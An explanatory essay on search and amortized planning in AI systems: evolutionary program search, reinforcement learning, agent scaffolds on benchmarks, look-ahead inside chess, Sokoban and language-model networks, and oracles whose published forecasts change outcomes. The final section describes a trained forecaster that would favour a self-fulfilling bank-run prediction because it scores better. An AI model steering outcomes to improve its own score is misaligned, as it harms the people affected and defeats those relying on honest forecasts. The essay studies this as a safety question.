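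The comparison has weaknesses, since ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. *CodeEvolve* (2025) also gives opposing evidence. With a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, its full evolutionary system needed less than half as many evaluations to match its simplest version on a circle-packing problem. On a similar problem with 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve. In CodeEvolve, Qwen did as well as Gemini 2.5 at packing circles into a square but clearly worse at packing hexagons.

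FunSearch's results without evolution seem to conflict with those of Gideoni and colleagues, but the models and tasks were very different. FunSearch used a fast model from 2023 and generated millions of programs. A stronger model may produce good programs within a few hundred samples, so evolution may add less. Evolution may therefore matter most when the model's proposals are weak or the problem needs many small steps, though nobody has tested this directly across models.

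Information from people made a more consistent difference. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing contains expert hints. The system found the best known result in all three runs with the hints, and in one of three without them. On a problem about uncertainty inequalities, AlphaEvolve and all the methods Gideoni and colleagues tested lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they restated the problem to allow a wider class of functions, every method they tried reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

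Published research can supply such information too. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) added a literature search to an evolutionary system and raised its score on a circle-packing task from 2.735 to 2.981. Setting up the evaluator can also take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

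A search with a noisy evaluator can miss good proposals. Gideoni and colleagues had several systems design programs that call a small language model repeatedly to answer questions from a mathematics competition. The systems chose their designs from about 100 noisy results each, and accuracy then fell by more than 10% on new questions. Asking the small model several times and taking the most common answer worked better. When the researchers tested the top designs more thoroughly before choosing, plain sampling found a design about as good as a ten-answer vote. The proposals had been adequate, but the original selection had favored designs that scored well by luck.

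### Does reinforcement learning add new proposals?

Language models first learn from text that people wrote, and many developers then train them further by reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, the model samples answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This could teach the model new methods or make it more consistent at using methods it already has.

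*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues for the second view. It compares models trained by reinforcement learning with the *base models* they started from and finds that the trained models' lines of reasoning already lay within the base models' distributions. As training went on, the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed. Six popular reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

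An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise ordinary performance while reducing coverage.

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average with 1 sample | Average with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | nearly 100% |
| After training | 95% | one in a billion | 47.5% | 50% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning is the better choice for a single sample, but the base model is better when a perfect checker can select from 1,000 samples. This would make reinforcement learning a form of amortized planning that can lose some of the rarer answers.

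High coverage in such comparisons may include lucky guesses. Problems in MATH count as solved if the final answer is right, and a tiny model with 10,000 attempts can get many of them right by accident. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to easier school problems and found over 90% of them sound. This suggests that guessing explains little of that model's success on those problems, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of harder problems or weaker models like Pythia-160M. Guessing is much less of a concern for programs that have to pass thorough tests.

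Practically every text has some probability under the base model, so it also isn't clear how much it means to say that an answer was "already in" the model's distribution. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in ten takes more than 26 bits of selection. Someone who draws only 1,000 samples would see that as a new ability, even though the base model could in principle have produced the same answer. The useful question is therefore how far training can raise the probability of answers that are too unlikely to find by sampling from the base model.

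Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting distribution, as it did when AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go well from random weights. But AlphaGo Zero always had something to learn from, because every game it played had a winner. A language model that solves a problem once in a billion attempts will almost never earn a reward for it, so training will usually have nothing to reinforce.

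A *curriculum*, which orders problems so that each prepares for the next, can get round this. If practice on easier problems raised the chance of solving a hard one from one in a billion to one in a thousand, 1,000 samples would have a 63% chance of including a right answer, and training could then reinforce it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that such training can take a model beyond its base. This is compatible with the earlier result if that result applies to training on a fixed mixture of problems. In that case, the choice of problems affects how far training can take a model from a starting point limited by the base model's abilities.

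## How much do scaffolds add to language-model agents?

An agent that repairs software or plays a game may take hundreds of actions. Its scaffold, which many researchers call a *harness*, controls what input the language model gets before each action and what happens afterwards. Some parts of a scaffold search for better actions, while others only let the model use abilities it already has.

| Part of the scaffold | Example | Is it search? |
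|---|---|---|
| Tools | A command line for running programs | No, although the model can use it to write a search program |
| Memory and context management | A summary replaces old messages when the history gets too long | No |
| Decomposition | A prompt asks for a written plan before the first action | Only if the scaffold compares several plans |
| Retries | The model sees an error message and tries again | Yes, by trial and error |
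| Checking | Several calls to the model rate the proposed actions | Yes, if the ratings decide which action to take |

METR, an organisation that tests how capable AI systems are, describes two scaffolds in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). They differ mainly in how much they search. Under ReAct, the model chooses an action, sees the result and repeats. Under Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several actors propose actions and several raters compare them, all through calls to a language model. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action, so Triframe adds a small decision-time search that ReAct lacks.

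### Memory between moves in ARC-AGI-3

The scaffold with the largest recent effect added no search. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, all of which humans can solve. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long.

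| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores without and with the adapter, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With effort held equal, the adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. It also cost less at every setting.

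OpenAI had already studied the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show an effect in the same direction.

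The adapter's contribution is large by the removal test, but neither of these features proposes moves, forecasts their results or compares plans, so the adapter does none of the narrowing from possible moves to the chosen one. It mostly preserves the model's earlier work. Lost reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because the gap was still 61 points with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. ARC Prize reports no runs with only one of the two features, so their separate effects on Astra are unknown.

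The model matters at least as much as the harness here. Under the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a difference of 55 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effect of changing the model with that of changing the harness.

ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program checked its predictions against what happened in the game. The resulting system had an explicit predictor and planner outside the network, but Astra had written both, and the harness only provided a place to run them.

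### Search over answers in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, gives a better example of a scaffold that does search. In each task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, built a solver around existing models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. It collects up to 29 candidate answers, some from reasoning in text, some from images of the grids and some from code. If the early candidates agree strongly, it stops there. Three language-model judges then read all the candidates' reasoning in one prompt. Each judge gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, and the two grids with the most points become the guesses.

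| System | Score on ARC Prize's non-public tasks |
|---|---|
| Land's solver | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro alone | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 54.0% |

This was the highest verified score in early February 2026, at a cost of $38.99 per task. Part of the 18.7-point gain over GPT-5.2 Pro may come from combining models that succeed on different tasks, rather than from search over a single model's answers. On the public tasks, the judges solved seven more test cases than a majority vote would have, and accounted for 13% of the total cost.

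As with repeated sampling in general, the solver can succeed only if at least one candidate is correct. On one public task, all 29 candidates were wrong, so it failed. Land also found that adding detailed reasoning instructions and repeated refinement of earlier answers to the scaffold made the candidates more alike, which lowered the score.

### Minimal scaffolds on coding tasks

A very simple scaffold does well on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, which suggests that not much of an agent's competence comes from its scaffold. The SWE-agent team at Princeton and Stanford wrote mini-SWE-agent, whose agent is about 100 lines of code. It gives the model a command line as its only tool and appends each step to the history. The team reports a score of over 74%. In an earlier post, the team reported 65% for the same scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with the 70% that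 Anthropic had reported using its own unpublished scaffold.

The maintainers of SWE-bench now use mini-SWE-agent to compare language models directly. The scores call for some caution, because Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page rates the benchmark as flawed. If the models' training data included some of the solutions, the choice of scaffold would also matter less on this benchmark than on new problems.

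METR found no statistically significant difference between its general scaffolds and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, even though Anthropic and OpenAI optimised those agents for their own models. It used its own tasks and measured *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete about half the time. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of them, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5%.

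When METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, the result barely changed. But the commercial scaffolds normally have a user to check on them, and METR's versions had some minor flaws. Searching before every action, as Triframe does, doesn't seem to help every model. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 does better with Triframe.

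Two other comparisons found that the harness had small effects on quality. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models in three harness settings on 36 AI research tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's best score out of three attempts by at most 0.035 and did not change the models' ranking. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which covers investment banking work, the harness had a modest effect on quality and a much larger one on running time.

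### Scaffold against model in the same table

The fairest comparison runs several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four general-purpose harnesses on three benchmarks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tested three models in three scaffolds on software issues. From their tables, one can work out the gap between the best and worst scaffold for each model, and between the best and worst model in each scaffold. These are the average gaps in percentage points:

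| Benchmark | Changing the scaffold | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks) | 14.6 | 49.2 |
| ALE-CLI (professional work) | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (software issues) | 3.4 | 8.7 |

The model appears to matter far more than the scaffold on Terminal-Bench 4 only when the comparison includes Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did much worse than the other models. Without them, the averages are 16 points for the scaffold and 19 for the model. A scaffold can matter a lot when choosing between two strong models, but no scaffold in the table brings a weak model up to their level.

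Dan and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in success each factor explains. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%, with most of the rest due to variation between runs. The scaffold had more influence on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, with similar accuracy.

In other comparisons, the scaffold matters more than the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with a generalist scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12% respectively with the same scaffolds. Switching scaffolds changed the score by 34 points for either model, while switching models changed it by 22 points with either scaffold.

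Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how similarly models rank under different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another. Li and colleagues found an extreme disagreement on Terminal-Bench 4, where Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in the OpenHands harness but lost to it by 30 points in PI. So a scaffold doesn't add a fixed amount to a model's score, because the same scaffold can suit one model and hinder another.

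Li and colleagues read through the agents' actions to find out why. In a sample of 192 responses to failures, the model had started 180 of them without any prompt from the harness. What differed was often whether the model got a usable error message:

- PI sets no time limit on commands by default. In 34 runs, the agent waited on a final command that never finished. Astra usually set its own time limits, which helps explain why it did well in PI.
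- OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert.
- openJiuwen lets a model continue after a response reaches the length limit. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to score above zero.

The model chooses the plan, and these features determine whether it can carry out and correct that plan. A missing time limit can hurt performance as much as a bad decision.

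### Planning moves from the scaffold into the model

Scaffolds made more difference on SWE-bench Verified when models were weaker. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together, the range is 73.2% to 77.6%. Scores with one scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, rose from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% for Opus 4.5. The range may have narrowed partly because higher scores leave less room for improvement.

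The SWE-agent team has another explanation. In 2024, developers trained models mainly to chat, so scaffolds needed special tools and complicated procedures to get useful work out of them. By 2025, developers were training models specifically to code as agents. This training uses reinforcement learning to reward whole attempts made inside a scaffold, not just single answers. A scaffold might once have included instructions to inspect the files, make a plan and test the result, but a model that has learned these habits no longer needs the instructions.

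This is another case of amortized planning. The model learns a procedure that a programmer once wrote into its wrapper, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network learned to approximate a search. Removing the procedure from the finished agent's wrapper then reduces performance only slightly, even if the procedure was essential in training.

Training inside a scaffold can also make a model depend on it. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained, so a harness that discards the reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation. Li and colleagues cite research in which agents trained in a minimal harness got much worse when their tools changed. In another experiment they cite, reinforcement learning improved one model by 0.6 points in its developer's own harness and by 22.6 points in Codex. But a developer's harness is not always the best one for its model. In Li and colleagues' tests,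 Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three benchmarks, while Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

Stronger models do not always depend less on the scaffold, although Starace (2026) predicted that they would before running the experiment in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. He compared ReAct with two scaffolds that make the model plan first, using questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed accuracy by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, by less for the smaller Claude models, and by only 6 points for GPT-5.5. (The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software fault and falls to 14 if those runs are counted as failures.) But ReAct had a different set of tools, and Starace had switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, so the planning scaffolds may have replaced some of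 the reasoning that Opus would normally do.

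## Can a network plan when no search program surrounds it?

AlphaGo Zero's network plays strong Go with its search switched off, and recent language models follow good working procedures that scaffolds once had to provide. Each network might be recalling the results of the procedure that an outside program used to supply, or it might be carrying out something like that procedure internally. The difference matters when the objective is new, because recalled answers to old problems may not help, but an internal search could still find new ones.

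### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022), the first version of his essay on the subject, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes *direct optimization*, which includes decision-time search, from *amortized optimization*, which includes amortized planning. For choosing an action $a$ in a situation $s$, they look like this:

$$\text{direct: } a = \arg\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U \mid s, a'] \qquad\qquad \text{amortized: } a = f_{\phi}(s), \;\; \phi = \arg\min_{\phi'} \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[L(a^*, f_{\phi'}(s))\big]$$

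Here $D$ is a collection of situations with good actions $a^*$, and $L$ penalises the network $f$ for answers that differ from $a^*$. The direct method searches over actions when choosing one, while the amortized method searches over the network's parameters $\phi$ during training and afterwards only evaluates $f$. Given enough computing power, a direct optimizer can find a plan unlike any it has produced before, whereas an amortized optimizer depends on how well the network generalises from its data. *Beren's Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimisation*, a later summary of the idea, treats the two as ends of a spectrum, which fits systems like MuZero that use both.

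A network that chooses well with no search program around it may have stored search results during training, may look ahead internally before it chooses, or may imitate planners in its training data. These explanations can overlap. Millidge points out that for some problems, the best way to reproduce a set of solutions may be to solve the problems, so amortized training could produce a direct optimizer inside the network. He thought this would be difficult for the networks of the time, because they pass each input through a fixed number of layers, without loops or support for branching.

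### Chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can learn to predict the results of a chess engine's search. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, search each legal move for 50 milliseconds in every position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the system uses the network to estimate the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest value.

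| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's policy alone | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero's policy alone | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish as used to label the data | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

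Against people in fast online games, the transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. It could not have reached that level by memorising positions, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. But its tournament rating was 412 points below its teacher's, so by the usual rating formula it would score about 9% against the teacher.

The transformer chooses its moves without search, but its skill comes from search, because every number it learned from was produced by searching for good play by both sides.

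The system's failures are typical of a player with no plan. When several moves all have a predicted value near 100%, it may start one winning line, switch to another on the next turn, and end up drawing the game. In games against people and bots, Ruoss and colleagues therefore consulted Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, when the top five moves all scored above 99%, so search sometimes helped finish won games. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that a single tactical blunder decided most of the games the system lost to bots. The rating of a smaller version, with 9 million parameters, fell from 2,054 in standard chess to 1,539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting places.

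For comparison, Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model trained mainly to predict text. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and was rated 1,755 against bots. Nobody trained it to play chess using a chess engine's evaluations, so its skill most likely comes from imitating recorded games.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

None of these results shows what happens inside a network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero. The network learned to match the results of tree searches, but the researchers studied it with the search program switched off. It has 15 layers and processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes words, so researchers can examine what it has computed about a particular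 square.

In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on what it has computed about h4, where nothing happens until later. Jenner and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives the right move.
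2. Change one detail of the board, chosen so that it alters this network's preferred move but hardly affects a weaker network.
3. Run the network on the changed board and save its activations, the numbers it computes along the way.
4. Run the original puzzle again, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones.

If replacing the activations for a square sharply lowers the probability of the right move, that square held information the network needed. The test used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and the weaker one doesn't. Replacing the layer 10 activations for the square of the third move (counting each player's turn separately) had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the changed detail, replacing the one with the largest effect in each puzzle had an average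 effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to only about 37%.

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions, and one head in layer 12 often passed information from the third move's square to the first's. A second, much smaller intervention set that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the probability by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. Jenner and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple formula that reads information out of a network's activations. It identified the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

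Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed the effect further, to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh, which is the player's own fourth, seems to be near the limit, because the probe could barely detect it. Cruz also used 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly split between two good first moves. Disrupting the square of one move's follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the other move. This suggests that the network takes account of more than one line of play, a possibility Jenner and colleagues hadn't tested.

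The network may find the right line and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer preferred the right move and the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Patching and probing gave much the same results as on puzzles the network solved, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. The last layers then replaced the winning move, usually a sacrifice, with a quieter one.

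Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. They adjusted the activations in layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The search that supplies the network's training targets would have put 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so the training objective did not cause the problem. The late layers also usually improve play greatly. Playing the moves preferred after layer 11 gives a rating of 1,117, compared with 2,268 for the final output.

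So look-ahead is one influence on the network's choice, and stored preferences can outweigh it. It also does not replace the search program. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, 400 simulations added 566 points to the rating of Leela's policy.

### Sokoban networks

Leela's network learned from a search program, so networks trained on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, are a better test of whether planning can arise without one. The most-studied of these learned by *model-free reinforcement learning*. It tried actions and received rewards, with no world model or examples of good play. It is also *recurrent*, which means it applies its three layers repeatedly, three times before each action, and carries its internal state over to the next step. This gives it the loops that Millidge thought a search would need.

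Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a probe to read from the network's state which way a box would next leave each square. It predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the state so that the probe gave a different direction, the box followed the new direction 49% of the time on average. In many of the failures, the new direction would have got the box stuck. The figure was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if the box followed any that didn't get it stuck. A similar probe for the player's movements predicted fairly well, but editing the state in the same way changed the player's direction only 7% of the time, so reading a plan out of a network is not enough to show that the network uses it.

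The network plans better when it has more time. Showing it the opening position for six extra steps before letting it move raised its success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on harder levels. Without the extra steps, the network sometimes walks in circles before a push it can't undo, and its plan changes 60% faster while it circles. Taufeeque and colleagues think the circling gives it time to compute.

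They distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They found strong evidence that the network forms a plan, but little that it searches. The network sometimes dropped one plan for another, but they found no sign that it held two at once or stored a value for each, and its use of extra time didn't match the effort an A* search would need on the same level. They have low confidence in this negative result because the network could be searching with a heuristic they didn't look for.

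*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* goes further, concluding that networks in the same family plan by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future actions. The two studies agree that the network forms a plan and acts on it, but differ on whether it evaluates alternatives. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes in more detail how the network stores its plan. Many of the network's internal channels each represent a tendency to move in one direction, either soon or later.

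Repeatedly improving a single plan lies somewhere between recalling an answer and comparing several. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piche and colleagues, 2021) studies a deliberate version of this in reinforcement learning. It notes that a network that maps each situation to an action in a single step can give poor results, and proposes iterative methods instead.

### Rhymes and planning horizons in language models

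A language model produces one word or part of a word at a time, but it may also consider later ones. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* presented this as evidence that such models are more than sophisticated autocomplete.

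The evidence for planning comes from experiments that changed that activity. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The model had therefore chosen the last word about seven words ahead and written the line to end with it. That is a plan in the sense Taufeeque and colleagues use. It would be a search only if the model had compared how the lines ending in "rabbit" and "habit" would turn out, and the experiment doesn't establish this.

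Studies of how far ahead language models look have mostly found short horizons. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews several of them. A probe on GPT-2, an early model, could predict words up to four tokens ahead (a token is a word or part of one), but only from some layers. Another study found little evidence of future words in small models and a modest amount in larger ones. In each case the researchers fixed the distance in advance, so they could have missed a plan over a different distance.

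Probe results can also make a network seem to plan more than it does. After "Once", a probe might correctly predict "time" three words later just because "Once upon a time" is a common phrase. To be part of a plan, the later word would have to influence the choice of words before it, as "rabbit" did.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) studied models working on artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text. It compressed their internal states into short codes and measured how much information the codes carried about later output. How far ahead the codes were informative depended on the task. Predictions drew mostly on recent computation, though earlier computation still carried some information. The models also retained information about correct continuations other than the one they produced. A search would need to keep such alternatives available, but a model that is merely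 uncertain between two continuations would do so too.

These measurements concern what a model does before it writes the next word. The fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute for each word, but a model that writes out its reasoning can compute much more in total, because it can read what it has written and continue from there. It can propose a plan, find a flaw and try another, with no search program around it. Millidge described prompting a model to reason step by step as a way to elicit a very basic form of direct optimization, and developers have since trained models to reason at much greater length.

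### Planning or stored patterns?

A sceptic can accept nearly all of these experiments and still doubt that the networks plan. Knight sacrifices that open a line for a rook are a standard theme in chess. A network might have stored the theme as one pattern, including the square where the rook gives mate. Disrupting that square would then spoil the match and make the knight move less likely, as Jenner and colleagues observed, even if the network never computed what happens after the capture. Cruz admits that he can't tell from his results whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. The tasks are also narrow, and the chess puzzles came from a set chosen to make look-ahead likely.

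The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when a familiar pattern leads to an unfamiliar result. Cruz suggests testing chess networks on positions unlike those in training, or under slightly different rules. Changing the rules could be unfair, since a network trained on the old rules has no information about the new ones. New arrangements under the same rules are a better test, and the existing evidence from them is mixed. The drop of 515 points in Fischer random chess suggests that the small transformer relied heavily on familiar patterns. The Sokoban network did better. It had trained only on 10×10 levels, but after Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage with their probes, it could solve some much larger ones, including a 13×17 level.

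A more direct test would change what the network predicts about one of two plans and nothing else. If the network compares outcomes, it should switch to the other plan when, and only when, the altered outcome becomes the worse of the two. This should hold even for pairs of plans that never occurred together in training. Cruz's experiment with pairs of good moves comes closest, but it disrupted information about a later move without controlling how good the predicted result was. Taufeeque and colleagues looked in the Sokoban network for a stored value that such a test could change and didn't find one.

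The transformer beats most people at chess whichever explanation is right, so the difference may matter little for a fixed task. It matters more when deciding what to call a predictor. In a diagram of the system, the transformer is a predictor that gives the chance of winning after each move, and the planner is a loop over about 30 legal moves. Yet nearly all of the planning is in the forecasts, because Stockfish did it before the transformer was trained. Leela's network would still look several moves ahead if its search program were deleted. The absence of a search loop in a system's wrapper therefore doesn't show that the network inside doesn't plan. Whether a predictor that plans internally might also have goals of its own is a separate question, because a network can work out a winning line without any lasting aim.

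## Could a predictor be dangerous with no planner attached?

Even a predictor without goals might do harm, because publishing a prediction can change the event it predicts. Training can also give a predictor aims that nobody intended. And a predictor that predicts people accurately may reproduce their aims. These possibilities need separate treatment, because a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

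### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose an oracle publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month, and the bank's depositors read it. If the published chance is below 20% (an invented threshold), they stay calm. If it is 20% or more, they rush to withdraw their money. If the oracle publishes nothing, rumours still do some damage.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure |
|---|---|
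| None | 30% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 99% |
| 99% | 99% |

Only the predictions of 5% and 99% are still correct after they are published. Either would be an honest answer, and the question gives no basis for choosing between them.

Social scientists have argued about forecasts that affect what they predict since the 1920s, as Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, proved that a self-consistent forecast exists if people's reactions vary continuously with the published figure. Machine-learning researchers now call this *performative prediction*, after the title of a 2020 paper by Perdomo and others. Heitzig sees the difficulty as there usually being several self-consistent answers, so something has to pick one.

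Training might determine which forecast the oracle gives. Suppose the developers score the oracle on how its published forecasts turn out, using squared error. The expected error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the forecast of a run. The second error is almost five times smaller because forecasting a run makes the outcome more certain, so training would favour that forecast even though nobody wanted the bank to fail. Steering the world in a complicated way would require many such questions, but ruining the bank takes only the one bit of selection needed to choose between two answers.

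Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed scoring an oracle only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. An oracle asked for the probability of a bank run then does best by answering 30%. Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes that nobody reads it, which is false as soon as somebody does. The objection is strong here. Although the oracle can't improve its score by causing a run, depositors who read "30%" start one, and the true probability becomes 99%.

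LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, takes a different approach. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose asking the predictor about each possible answer separately. For example, it could be asked how likely the bank would be to fail if it published 10%. That question has one correct answer, 5%, and a separate program can decide what to publish. They acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. One difficulty is that the oracle publishes only one figure each time, so the records never show what would have happened if it had published another.

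The separate program still has to choose between 5% and 99%. LawZero's later design lets it use written criteria that people can audit, such as a preference for the answer with less predicted harm. Heitzig would instead remove the choice by having the oracle publish a range. Under his rule, the oracle starts with the chance of failure if it publishes nothing. It then adds the chances that would result if readers acted on any part of the range so far, and stops when there are no new ones to add. For the bank, the range starts at 30%. Publishing 30% leads to 99%, so the range becomes 30–99%. Every figure in that range also leads to 99%, so the range stops growing (assuming depositors never react more extremely to a range than to the figures in it).

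Nobody chose that answer, but publishing it starts the run, and it leaves out the only forecast that would have saved the bank. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that someone who starts from the no-forecast figure and keeps asking would never arrive at the omitted forecast. He also offers a version that includes every self-consistent figure, but here it gives 5–99%, a range too wide to be much use to depositors. An explicit preference for the less harmful answer works better in this case, provided the people who write it down have the right idea of harm.

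### Aims that training might produce

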